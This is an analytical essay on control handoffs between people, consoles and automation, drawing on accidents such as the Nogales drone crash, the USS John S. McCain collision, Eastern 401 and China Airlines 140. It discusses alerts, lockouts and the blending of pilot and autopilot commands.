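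On 24 November 2015, an Air National Guard crew was flying an MQ-9A by satellite in the US Central Command area when the aircraft's starter-generator failed. The crew completed the emergency checklists and arranged to pass the aircraft to the nearest crew that could land it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on this accident, the receiving crew had not calibrated its station to fly the MQ-9A. As soon as that crew took control, at 14,000 feet, the engine went into reverse thrust and the aircraft stalled.

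The crew that had just given up control saw the reverse-thrust indication on its own display. The receiving crew asked the first crew to "take it back", and it did. Handing control back quickly was evidently not enough to undo the mismatch, as the aircraft had already fallen 8,000 feet in less than a minute and all three of its flight control units had failed. The instructor pilot steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground.

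### A safety pilot's controller left at "disarm"

A station with mismatched settings can also join a flight already under way. On 25 March 2025, a 39-kilogram civil delivery drone, the Phoenix Wings Orca, was flying between a farm and a field beside a hospital in Coventry, England. A remote pilot several miles away flew it from a computer. A safety pilot at the hospital had a short-range controller that could take over in an emergency. The computer and the controller could each be set to "arm", which lets the motors run, or "disarm", which cuts their power. The pilots kept these settings the same by talking over the radio.

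The AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) concludes that the safety pilot most likely set his controller to "disarm" after the drone landed at the farm, as the procedure required, and left it there when the drone took off again. The setting had no effect at first because the drone was out of the controller's range. Fifty-two seconds after takeoff, the drone came within range, received the "disarm" signal and cut its motors at a height of 60 metres. The operator had not realised that disarming also disabled the emergency parachute. The drone fell into a wood open to the public, and nobody was hurt.

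The manufacturer had foreseen this situation, and its software was supposed to ignore a "disarm" signal until the switch had moved from "disarm" to "arm" and back. A switch that had been at "disarm" all along would therefore have no effect. In November 2024 the manufacturer added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to remove glitches from the controller's signal. The filter stopped this protection from working, and the manufacturer had not tested the new version with a controller already set to "disarm".

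Afterwards the manufacturer corrected the software, and the operator added a check that the two pilots' switches match. The manufacturer also considers the safety pilot unnecessary, since no other operator of the type uses one. This argument has some merit, but the manufacturer has an interest in making it because its own software failed. A second controller gives another person the means to prevent an accident, but it also adds switches that somebody has to keep matched.

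### Testing the remedies against Nogales

A checklist could have prevented the Nogales crash even though the first console had locked up. The lockup froze the screens but did not move the physical levers, so the pilot needed only to copy their positions to the second console. Settings that appear only on a screen are harder to copy, because a frozen screen may show old values.

People skip checklist steps, especially when something has just broken. If pilots switch consoles 40 times a year and forget the lever in 1% of switches, the engine will stop about once every two and a half years. Having a second person read the items aloud should lower that rate, and CBP's procedures called for the technician to do this.

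Checklists also take attention away from flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash* describes an instructor with 767 hours on the MQ-9A who was "preoccupied with the handover checklist" and did not recognise the warnings when his aircraft stalled. This is probably the crash of 7 June 2016 in Nevada, which the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* places about two minutes after a handover. Matching the settings before control passes is safer, because somebody else is still flying.

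Williams recommends showing the receiving pilot all the critical settings during a transfer, and calls for research to identify them. A short list of the settings that differ would be easier to use than a full list. At Nogales, it would have had one vital line, showing that the fuel valve was open and would close on transfer. The second console could not safely have relied on the frozen console for the valve's current state, but it could have got it from the aircraft, if the aircraft reported it. However, this crew missed an engine-out warning on a crowded screen, and might well have missed this line too.

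Williams also proposes what he calls a yoked interface, in which a protocol makes every setting at the receiving station match the sending station's. The data could travel directly between the stations or through the aircraft's data link. At Nogales, a direct copy would have come from a console that had locked up, and the system could not diagnose how far a lockup extended, so the copied settings might have been sound, out of date or missing. Copying the settings the aircraft was using would have avoided this problem.

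Even if software copies the settings, it cannot move a lever that has no motor. If the software holds the fuel valve open while the lever stays in the middle, the pilot's first touch on the lever could stop the engine. The console would have to ignore the lever until the pilot had moved it to the copied position, much as the Orca's software was meant to ignore a switch that nobody had moved.

Carrigan and colleagues recommend a warning and a lockout if someone attempts a transfer while the controls do not match. In 2007 the NTSB knew of a proposed change of this kind but could not assess it, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the necessary details. A lockout that compared the lever's position with the state of the aircraft's fuel valve would have stopped the Nogales transfer until the pilot moved the lever. If the lockout had required a response from the first console, it might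 have blocked the transfer permanently.

Even a permanent refusal to transfer control would have been better than what happened. The engine would have kept running and the autopilot was holding height, speed and heading, so cutting the link would probably have produced the climb the crew wanted. But there may be no time for a refusal when an aircraft needs constant attention or, as in 2015, its battery is dying. Designers can add an override, but a pilot in a hurry may use it without finding out why the system refused. It seems best to limit the lockout to the few settings that can destroy the aircraft, and best of all to put the engine cutoff on a control that does nothing else.

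Crews of General Atomics drones later reported progress. In *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, Concannon and Worrells surveyed 39 crew members in 2012. Of these, 34 agreed that their aircraft had measures against inadvertent engine shutdown, but only 24 agreed that audible warnings of critical faults were adequate. The survey recorded opinions and did not establish which measures were in place, and Concannon worked for General Atomics.

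### What to compare

A system that compares only the positions of levers and switches at the two stations would miss several of the other accidents.

| Accident | Would comparing positions have caught it? | What else the check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Altair, 2004 | Yes, if the failed console's setting was still readable | The aircraft's own fuel setting as a backup |
| Hunter, switch on the control box | Probably | Nothing more |
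| Hunter, autopilot off | No, the fault was in the aircraft | The state of the autopilot |
| Shadow | No, the command was in a queue | An aircraft's identity and an expiry time on every command |
| MQ-9, 2012 and 2015 | No, the same throttle position could mean different thrust | The thrust that each station would command |
| Orca | Not by radio at takeoff, when the controller was out of range | A spoken check before takeoff, and a fresh comparison on coming into range |

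A better check would predict what the vehicle would do under the new station's current inputs, including any queued commands, and compare that with what the vehicle is doing now. It would have flagged the closed fuel valve at Nogales and the reverse thrust in 2015, regardless of how the levers looked. A software update can break this check too, as happened with the Orca's filter, so developers need to test a mismatched handoff again after every change.

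## Disengagements and transfers that nobody notices

The pilot at Nogales knew he had moved control to another console and was wrong only about a lever. Control can also move without anyone intending or noticing it, so that control authority (A) changes while everyone's belief about it (B) stays the same.

An unnoticed disengagement or transfer can happen in several ways. A pilot who leans lightly on the control column can switch off a mode such as altitude hold. A stronger force causes a partial disengagement, in which the autopilot stops controlling one axis of movement, such as roll, but continues to control the others. Automation that has been correcting a growing problem reaches its limit, and the vehicle starts to drift. Or somebody at a console transfers one function to another station and moves a second function with it.

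### The loss of steering on the USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. The Naval Safety Command's summary of the accident, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, describes a bridge team of 14. The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the thrust of the two propeller shafts. He was holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to keep the current from pushing the ship off course.

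At 05:19 the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both jobs and ordered the crew to split them. The helmsman would keep the steering, and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, would take the throttles at another console. While transferring throttle control, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. They also "un-ganged" the throttles, so each shaft had its own control.

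The helmsman found he could no longer move the rudder and reported a loss of steering. With the rudder no longer angled to the right, the ship began a slow turn to port (left). The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, and the order passed through two officers to the lee helmsman, who pulled back the throttle for the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept turning at its previous speed, which made the ship turn to port faster.

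A sailor at the after steering station, a separate station for controlling the rudder, then took over. He did not know that his station already had an indicated rudder position of 33 degrees left, and the rudder swung hard left as soon as he had control. This was the same kind of mismatch as at Nogales. Several more transfers followed in the time left.

The tanker *Alnic MC* was travelling in the same direction. Its master saw the destroyer turn but at first expected it to pass ahead of him, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner. He reduced speed when a collision looked likely. At about 05:24, the tanker hit the destroyer at roughly 9.5 knots, opening a hole 28 feet across. One sleeping compartment flooded in less than a minute, and ten of the twelve sailors in it died. Another 48 people on the destroyer were injured.

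The trade publisher GlobalSpec puts about three minutes between the report of lost steering and the collision, which gives the following approximate timeline.

| Time | Event | Who had the steering (A) | Who was meant to have it (R) | What the crew believed about steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 05:19 | One sailor steers and sets the thrust | Helm | Helm | The helm has it |
| 05:19 | Order to split the two jobs | Helm | Helm | The helm will keep it |
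| About 05:21 | Steering moves along with thrust | Lee helm | Helm | It has failed |
| Soon after | The lee helmsman slows one shaft | Lee helm | Helm | It has failed |
| Late in the sequence | After steering takes over | After steering | After steering, apparently | The after station has it |
| About 05:24 | Collision, after more transfers | Changed several times | Unclear | Unclear |

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary of its findings, states that steering control was available at all times. The crew believed that nobody had control, when a sailor on the same bridge had it. They therefore mistook a misplaced function for a breakdown, and their response brought in a third station with its rudder setting hard over.

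The boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted an NTSB finding that pressing the "emergency-override-to-manual" button on the ship control console would have restored control of the steering and likely avoided the collision. The button would probably have worked whichever explanation was right. A control like this is valuable because the person using it doesn't need to know which station has control.

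### Why one console could take the steering

The crew was running the steering system in backup manual mode. NTSB investigators concluded that this mode removed a safeguard against inadvertent transfers and so allowed "unilateral" transfers, which one station can complete alone. The safeguard was presumably some form of consent from the other station. The investigators thought the transfer probably began at the lee helm.

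Software transferred control between people in this accident. No autonomous system gave up or received control, so the accident is not evidence about how well crews work with autonomy. It is relevant because crews of uncrewed vehicles also use software to divide functions between consoles, and could lose track of a function in the same way.

The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures, and listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. There is a good case for that ranking, because the lee helmsman was on temporary duty from a cruiser with a very different console, and the bridge team did not follow its own emergency procedure, which required it to warn nearby ships. Rearranging the controls so close to other traffic was a separate decision that also raised the risk.

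Only one of the NTSB's seven recommendations concerned the design of the consoles. It asked the Navy to follow an industry standard, ASTM F1166, when modernising its steering and control systems. Others covered training, written procedures, technical manuals for linking the throttles, radio use and rest. The remaining one was to instruct destroyers with this equipment to stay in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. The Navy could issue that instruction quickly, but crews are likely to move control between stations in an emergency, when the exception may leave them without the safeguard.

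### A nudge that switched off altitude hold

An autopilot can also drop a mode without the crew noticing. On 29 December 1972 Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a civil Lockheed L-1011, was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose wheel failed to come on. Investigators later found that both bulbs in the light had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, turned on the autopilot and tried to find out whether the wheel was down. About six minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two more died later.

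The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) explains how the autopilot could stay on without holding the altitude. Its basic mode, control wheel steering, kept the aircraft at the same angle to the horizon until a pilot changed that angle with light pressure on the wheel. Altitude hold was an extra function that turned off if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with a force of 15 pounds (about 7 kilograms) on one of the two autopilots, or 20 pounds on the other. When it turned off, a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels, but the autopilot's engagement lever did not move and no disconnect warning appeared.

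The NTSB inferred from the flight recorder that the aircraft pitched down slightly 288 seconds before impact, just as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and check the wheel. The captain may have pushed the control wheel while turning to speak, although nobody can establish that he did. The NTSB also inferred that the autopilot spent the rest of the flight in control wheel steering for pitch.

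Starting 160 seconds before impact, somebody reduced engine power in steps, probably to keep the speed down. The autopilot would have raised the nose to compensate if altitude hold had been on, but it was off, so the aircraft descended. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, and nobody on the voice recording remarked on it. A flashing amber light should have accompanied the chime, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not work below 2,500 feet. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

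The different force settings could have made things worse. If the autopilot with the 15-pound setting had been on, a push between 15 and 20 pounds would have turned off altitude hold while the first officer's panel still showed it as on. The NTSB believed the other autopilot was on, in which case both panels were correct, but they didn't help the crew, who were looking at a light bulb.

Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in control wheel steering. The rule limited their experience of how little force the mode needed, and the NTSB thought it might have reduced their understanding of the mode. Pilots could still enter the mode by accident, because a nudge of the controls was enough to engage it. Crews therefore need to practise recognising a mode even when their organisation bans it.

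### How far a vehicle drifts before someone notices

A simple model helps to compare these cases. If a vehicle drifts at a constant rate r, and the crew takes a time T to detect it, the deviation D at that moment is:

D = r × T

Flight 401, for example, descended at 200 feet per minute after the first slight pitch-down, and the crew took 30 seconds to respond. The model gives a loss of 200 × 0.5 = 100 feet, which matches the height lost before someone raised the nose. At the same rate, an aircraft at 2,000 feet would take ten minutes to reach the ground. An alert set to sound after a 250-foot loss would go off at 75 seconds and leave 8 minutes and 45 seconds to react.

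The final descent left much less time because its rate increased. The chime sounded 66 seconds after the power reductions began, leaving the crew only 94 seconds. At the average rate up to the chime, the aircraft would have lost about 600 feet in the full 160 seconds, but it lost nearly 2,000 because each cut in power made the descent steeper. When a drift can reinforce itself like this, r × T with an early value of r underestimates the total drift.

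The crew also needs time to understand and correct the problem, and meanwhile the vehicle keeps drifting. According to research cited by the Russian investigators of a later accident, a pilot needs at least 3 seconds to readapt to the instruments after a brief distraction and 10 or 11 seconds after a long one. The crew of Flight 401 had been busy with the light for about four minutes, so the seven seconds left after the first officer spoke were probably too few.

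T depends most on whether anyone is watching. Company training required one pilot to monitor the aircraft at all times, but the captain never assigned the job, so R was blank for the task that would have let a pilot notice the change in A.

### An autopilot that controlled height but not roll

On 22 March 1994, Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed in Siberia and killed all 75 people on board. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) describes how the captain on duty, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, gave his seat to his daughter and then to his 15-year-old son Eldar. He did not formally hand control to the co-pilot, so he was still responsible for flying the aircraft while he stood behind the seat.

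Kudrinsky let his son turn the control wheel while he steered the aircraft with the autopilot's heading knob. The boy and the co-pilot were both holding their wheels when the autopilot tried to roll out of a turn. The combined force on the wheels reached 11 to 13 kilograms, and a safety mechanism that lets pilots overpower the autopilot disconnected it from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. The manual gave the disconnect force as 15 to 17 kilograms.

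No light or sound marked the disconnection, and the display kept showing the autopilot mode the crew had selected. A pilot alone at the controls would have felt the force on the wheel change, but the co-pilot was sharing that force with the boy and could attribute any change to him. The autopilot was still controlling altitude, so the altitude would have looked normal.

At 17:55:28 UTC the bank began to increase from about 15 degrees, at first too slowly for anyone to feel. Eldar was the first to notice. At 17:55:36, with the bank at 20 degrees, he asked, "Why is it turning?" The pilots looked for a reason for several seconds and decided that the aircraft had entered a holding pattern. A false course line, which the navigation display on this type of aircraft could produce, may have misled them. By 17:55:49 the bank had passed the operating limit of 45 degrees.

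The working half of the autopilot then made matters worse. A banked wing supports less of an aircraft's weight, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude, which brought the wing close to a stall and made the ailerons less effective. When the co-pilot finally turned his wheel to the left, at a bank of 63 degrees, the aircraft kept rolling. A full disconnection might have been safer, since the aircraft would probably have started losing height earlier, which the crew could have noticed.

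The co-pilot reacted six seconds after the bank reached 45 degrees. According to the investigators, the same delay would have been short enough if it had begun at 40 degrees or less. At the aircraft's roll rate, that is a difference of two or three seconds.

### Abrupt handbacks

Automation can also hide a problem by solving it. As long as its correction matches the disturbance, the crew sees a steady vehicle:

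visible drift = disturbance − correction

The automation can correct for a disturbance only up to a limit. If the disturbance grows past that limit, the vehicle starts to drift even though the automation is on. If the automation then disconnects, or somebody disconnects it, the correction drops to zero in an abrupt handback, and the person must suddenly counter the whole disturbance.

China Airlines Flight 006, a civil Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, came close to disaster in this way on 19 February 1985. It was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. The engines on the left pushed the nose to the right, which also tended to roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and the spoilers, panels on top of the wing, so it turned the control wheel further and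 further to the left. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) includes these readings from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
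| 10:14:50 | 20° left, returning to centre | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the bank changed by about one degree while the wheel turned three times as far as before. The aircraft's attitude did not show that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its correction. After the autopilot reached that limit, the aircraft began to roll the other way, slowly at first.

The captain disconnected the autopilot himself because he was worried about the falling airspeed and wanted to lower the nose faster. He apparently did this just before 10:14:50, when the wheel started to return to centre. He had not used the rudder. The first officer warned him that the aircraft was banking right, but it entered cloud, rolled through a full turn and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and parts of the tail had broken off.

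The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure for an engine failure told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and only then disconnect the autopilot. The turned wheel in front of the captain therefore showed how much control the autopilot was applying. This could help him only if he thought to read the wheel that way, and he had never had an engine fail in flight, although he had practised in a simulator.

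### What alerts and confirmations can fix

An alert can report either the change of control or its consequences. On Flight 401, an alarm for the loss of altitude hold would have sounded 288 seconds before impact, 194 seconds earlier than the chime. But pilots could also leave altitude hold deliberately by pressing on the wheel, and the autopilot could not distinguish this from an accidental bump, so a loud alarm for accidental changes would also sound at every intended one. An alert for a wrong altitude or a steep bank comes later, but it works whatever the cause, including causes the designers never thought of, so it makes sense to have both kinds of alert.

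A light going out is a poor signal. The Soviet airworthiness standard NLGS-3, which the Russian Ministry of Transport investigators quoted, set a better rule. It required an indication for any change of autopilot mode, and where a mode could change involuntarily, the signal had to be noticeable enough for pilots to detect the change in time. The A310 had no signal for the disconnection of its ailerons.

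Confirmation by the receiver is a common remedy for transfers between stations, but it might not have prevented the *John S. McCain* collision. If the transfer did start at the lee helm, the receiver would have been confirming his own mistake. The helmsman needed a prompt that named each function being transferred, such as "Release steering?" Requiring his consent could block a necessary transfer, as a lockout at Nogales might have done. In that case, the crew could still take control with the emergency button, provided they remembered it.

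Confirmation works less well when automation hands control to a person. An A310 pilot overpowering a faulty autopilot can't wait for a confirmation dialogue. The system can only announce that it has disconnected and keep doing so until somebody acknowledges it.

For abrupt handbacks, the most useful alert comes before the automation reaches its limit. On Flight 006, a warning at 20 degrees of wheel would have come about 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and about 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The warning would have needed to include an instruction, perhaps "trim rudder", because he already had a lot to diagnose. Lowering the threshold gives more time but produces more warnings about disturbances that the automation would have handled.

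Those extra warnings can give operators a reason to ignore alerts. Suppose a drone console has one real silent disengagement in 1,000 hours, and its alert always catches it but also sounds falsely every ten hours. Operators will hear 100 false alerts for each real one, so someone who ignores them all will be right about 99% of the time.

Alerts can also interfere with each other. On the A310, warnings about altitude and the autopilot had priority over the stall warning, which sounded five seconds late and for only four seconds. This may not have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was already shaking, which the investigators considered the best sign of the danger. Later the autopilot disconnected completely. The co-pilot did not press the button to acknowledge the disconnection, and the alarm sounded every three seconds until the end of the flight.

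The NTSB found a less obvious form of the same problem on the ground in Miami, where an air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet for Flight 401 more than half a minute before the crash. His radar system sometimes showed wrong altitudes for up to three scans, so he had learned not to trust a single reading. He asked the crew how things were coming along but didn't mention the altitude. They answered that they would like to turn back, and he returned to the five other flights he was handling.

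## Pilots and flight automation acting against each other

Flight 401 crashed because its autopilot had stopped holding altitude while the crew believed it was still doing so. Pilots and automation can also conflict when the automation is on and working as designed but the pilot gives opposing commands. Both then have control authority over the aircraft, and its path depends on how the designers combined the two sets of commands.

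### Four ways to combine two commands

Suppose a pilot commands 10 degrees of nose-down elevator (the hinged tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down) while the autopilot commands 6 degrees nose-up. If nose-up is positive, the human command u_h is −10 and the automation's command u_a is +6.

| Design | What the elevator does | What the pilot needs in order to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Add the commands | −10 + 6 = −4 | Enough control travel |
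| Let the pilot overpower the automation | −10 if the push is hard enough, otherwise +6 | Enough strength |
| Give one side priority | −10 or +6 | A rule that favours the pilot |
| Blend them in equal shares | −2 | A larger share |

Adding the pilot's and the automation's commands together leaves the pilot unsure what the automation is contributing. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe an experimental aircraft control that does this. If the pilot keeps the stick centred, the aircraft receives only the automation's input, and any movement of the stick adds to it. They object that pilots will find it hard to tell when and how to disagree with the automation, and that the aircraft will seem to handle differently from one moment to the next.

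A pilot who dislikes what the aircraft is doing will usually push or pull on the controls by instinct, but this may overpower the automation only while the pilot keeps hold of them. On 13 September 1993, an Air France Boeing 747 on a civil flight was landing in Tahiti when its automation started a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the pilot held the throttles back by hand and continued to land. One throttle then slipped out of his hand and moved to full forward thrust. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon. Four people had minor injuries.

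A priority rule avoids this conflict by giving one side full control. However, it may give control to the wrong side, or the other side may not detect that it has lost control.

Blending uses the formula

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_a

where α is the automation's share. At α = 0 the pilot flies alone, and at α = 1 the automation does. Designers can change α gradually, which makes blending attractive for handoffs, but a compromise between two good plans can be a bad one. If a drone is heading for a mast, and the pilot commands a 20-degree turn to the left while the automation commands 20 degrees to the right, equal shares will take it straight into the mast.

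A large α can also prevent the pilot from overriding the automation. With 15 degrees of elevator available, the pilot can cancel the automation's 6 degrees only if 15(1 − α) is at least 6α, so α can be no more than about 0.71. At α = 0.8, pushing the stick fully forward contributes 3 degrees nose-down and the automation contributes 4.8 nose-up, so the elevator still goes up by 1.8. If the automation then disconnects and α drops to zero, the handback is again abrupt, but this time because the pilot's own input takes the command from 1.8 degrees nose-up to 15 nose-down.

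### Feeling the disagreement through the controls

A pilot or driver could handle a conflict with the automation better if they could feel it. In haptic shared control, as Abbink and colleagues define it, the human and the automation both apply forces to the same stick or wheel, and only its position steers the vehicle. A car steering wheel that pushes back towards the lane centre works this way, as if a spring pulled it to the angle the automation has calculated. A stiffer spring gives the automation more authority, and one too stiff for the driver to overcome amounts to full automation.

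Haptic shared control is closely related to blending. Suppose the driver also acts like a spring, with stiffness K_h, pulling towards a preferred angle x_h, while the automation pulls towards x_a with stiffness K_a. The wheel settles at the angle x where the two pulls cancel:

K_h(x_h − x) = K_a(x − x_a)

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − α)x_h + αx_a, with α = K_a / (K_h + K_a)

The same blending formula applies here, but now the driver can change α by tensing their arms. If both sides are equally stiff, α is 0.5. If the driver then becomes three times as stiff, α falls to 0.25. The driver doesn't need to find a button or know what mode the car is in to do this.

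A conflict with automation can do harm even when the operator can feel it, as Griffiths and Gillespie found in a civil driving experiment in 2005. Abbink and colleagues report that the experiment's steering guidance improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. The researchers then put objects in the middle of the automation's planned path, so that drivers had to steer against the guidance. The drivers worked harder and hit more objects than when they steered without help, even though the researchers had kept the guidance weak so that drivers could still change lanes.

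A later design reduces the wheel's stiffness around the angle that would steer into an obstacle, so that the driver can easily turn either way, and then helps the driver turn in the chosen direction. In a simulator, this reduced crashes, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds faster than without guidance. But the automation has to detect the obstacle first, and drivers may need to steer against the automation because it has missed an obstacle.

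Abbink and colleagues favour haptic shared control, but they admit that most studies compare it with manual control rather than full automation, and that researchers have barely studied its long-term effects. The haptic feedback also reaches only the person whose hands are on the controls, which matters when another crew member is giving the orders.

### China Airlines 140 at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, a civil Airbus A300-600R, crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Before the crash, the captain had repeatedly told the first officer to push against the autopilot. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) reconstructs the conflict between the crew and the autopilot almost second by second.

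An A300 has two surfaces for raising and lowering its nose. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevator, which is hinged to the back of a larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser. The whole stabiliser can also tilt slowly to relieve the elevator of a steady load, an adjustment called trim. When the autopilot is flying, it moves the elevator first, and the trim system moves the stabiliser after a short delay (German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation, *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02*, 2004, on the same aircraft type).

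The first officer was flying by hand, with both autopilots off, when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. The go-around lever sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a hand reducing thrust. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed the mistake within five seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it".

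Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, someone switched on both autopilots. According to the FAA, it was the first officer, but the Commission could not determine who did it because neither pilot mentioned it. The pilots may have hoped the autopilots would return the aircraft to the descent path. But go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots began to fly a climb.

| Seconds after the lever moved | Event | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down |
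|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go-around mode starts | 5.3° | 0° to 1° |
| 13 | Autopilots on | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| 32 | Stabiliser reaches its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 44 | Autopilots off | 12.3° | Still nose-down |
| 52 | Automatic full thrust begins | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| 58 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | Near its limit |
| 66 | Captain decides to go around | 12.3° | Still nose-down |
| 100 | Impact | | |

The first officer kept pushing, on the captain's orders. The autopilots couldn't move the elevator against him, but they still controlled the stabiliser and tilted it to raise the nose. At first the two surfaces roughly cancelled each other out. The aircraft started descending again when he reduced thrust, so the pushing seemed to work. His own correction hid the growing problem from him, as the autopilot's correction had hidden it from the pilot on Flight 006.

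He also pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times, apparently to relieve the heavy force, but the switch did nothing while an autopilot was on. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the crew did not manage to leave it. Pressing the landing mode button was not enough, because a pilot first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance.

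After 44 seconds the first officer turned the autopilots off. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and two seconds later he said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." He had not told the captain how hard he had to push, and the Commission thinks this probably kept the captain from understanding the situation.

As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, another automatic system, which protected against stalling, applied full thrust. This pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, pushed the control wheel fully forward and reduced thrust, but the aircraft began to climb. He gave up on landing and increased thrust again. The nose rose to 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled at about 1,700 feet and crashed beside the runway.

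Airbus had let the pilot overpower the autopilot, but only on the elevator. Of the four designs, the aircraft as a whole ended up with addition, because the pilot's command went to the elevator and the autopilot's went to the stabiliser. There was no single A for the aircraft's pitch (how far its nose points up or down).

### How a pilot runs out of elevator

A pilot who holds the nose down against opposing trim needs more and more elevator. Suppose, for illustration, that one degree of stabiliser balances 2.5 degrees of elevator, the stabiliser moves at 0.2 degrees per second, and the elevator can move 15 degrees. The pilot runs out of elevator after 15 / 2.5 = 6 degrees of opposing trim, which takes

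15 / (2.5 × 0.2) = 30 seconds

For most of that time the aircraft can look normal. After 20 seconds the stabiliser has moved 4 degrees and the pilot is using 10 degrees of elevator to keep the flight path unchanged. Only 5 degrees of elevator are left to counter anything else, such as a gust or a burst of thrust that raises the nose. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot at that point, the 4 degrees of trim remain, and removing them at the same rate takes another 20 seconds.

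The stabiliser at Nagoya moved faster, by 7 degrees in about 17 seconds, or 0.4 degrees per second. At that rate the pilot in the example would have only 15 seconds. The other figures cannot be applied directly to the accident, because the aircraft's speed, thrust and attitude were changing. The Commission does confirm that a degree of stabiliser has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator, because the stabiliser, including the elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone.

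The same trim mechanism contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a civil airliner, that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Software called MCAS, which ran in the background during manual flight, received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly trimmed the stabiliser nose-down. The pilots pulled back, using the smaller elevator against the larger stabiliser, as the Nagoya crew had done in the opposite direction. Telling crews to disconnect the autopilot when in doubt would not have helped, because MCAS was moving the stabiliser.

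### A fix that was waiting for a repair

In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms on the control wheel switched off the A300's autopilot, but not in landing or go-around mode. In June 1993, before the Nagoya crash, Airbus published a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it on each aircraft the next time its flight control computers needed repair. No computers needed repair before the crash, so the airline had not installed the modification on any aircraft. The Commission believes that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim.

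Three earlier incidents on Airbus aircraft, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had shown the danger. In each, the crew pushed against the autopilot while it trimmed the other way. The most extreme was near Moscow in 1991. According to the FAA, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled, then climbed and stalled repeatedly until the crew recovered it after the fourth stall. At Helsinki in 1989, the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand, which showed that a pilot who recognised the problem could solve it.

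The stabiliser's movement was hard for the pilots to notice. The A300 normally made a sound when a pilot trimmed with the electric switch, but this sound was off while the autopilot was flying. Trim wheels beside the pilots turned and showed the stabiliser's position, but a pilot looking ahead could not see them, and the cockpit was dark.

The manual said the override existed to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot, but warned them not to override one that was working normally. The Commission thought pilots could find this contradictory. A pilot who sees the nose rise unexpectedly can't easily tell which case applies. The captain may not have learned to tell them apart in training either, because his simulator, according to French and Taiwanese officials, did not reproduce the override in go-around mode. The Commission couldn't determine whether this mattered.

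The FAA's account, in which the Commission focused primarily on crew error, understates how much the Commission criticised the design and the handling of the modification. The Commission's twelve causal factors include the crew's poor coordination and late change of control, but also the lack of a trim warning, the thrust protection, and the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to make the modification mandatory sooner. After the crash, the French authorities gave operators 24 months to install it, while the FAA gave US operators 60 days.

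The NTSB recommended that the autopilot disconnect when the pilot applies a set force to the controls, at any altitude and in any mode, and that crews be alerted whenever the stabiliser moves, whatever commanded it. Both recommendations are sensible, but a stabiliser moves often in normal flight, so crews would learn to ignore the alert. A more informative system would warn crews only when the stabiliser and elevator move in opposite directions for several seconds. In the worked example, a warning after three seconds would come when the pilot had used only 1.5 of the 15 degrees.

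### An automatic system that takes control from the pilot

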